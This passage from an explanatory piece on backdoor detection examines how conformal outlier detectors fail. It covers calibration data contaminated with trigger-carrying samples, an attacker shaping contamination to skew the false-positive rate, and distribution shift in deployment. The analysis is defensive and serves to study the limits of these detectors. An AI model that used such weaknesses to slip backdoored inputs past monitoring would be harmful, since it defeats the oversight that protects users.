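The guarantees also assume that the calibration samples are clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that contamination usually makes the FPR lower than intended, because outliers with high scores push the threshold up. The detector then misses more outliers. With 99 calibration samples and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. If one of those samples carries the trigger, another triggered input has at most an even chance of exceeding the threshold.

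The FPR can exceed its target if the contaminating samples score lower than clean ones, which an attacker might arrange, or if the defender discards the most suspicious calibration samples without checking them. For example, removing the five highest scores from 100 clean samples raises the average FPR from 5% to about 9%. Bashari and colleagues have people label the highest-scoring samples and remove only the confirmed outliers, but this works only if people can recognise poisoned samples.

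Finally, the clean inputs in deployment must come from the same distribution as the calibration samples. Yu's calibration and test images both came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so this was true by design. In deployment, a new camera or a different mix of users could change the distribution. In the example with 141 fitting samples, a 10% increase in the squared distances of clean inputs would roughly double the FPR.
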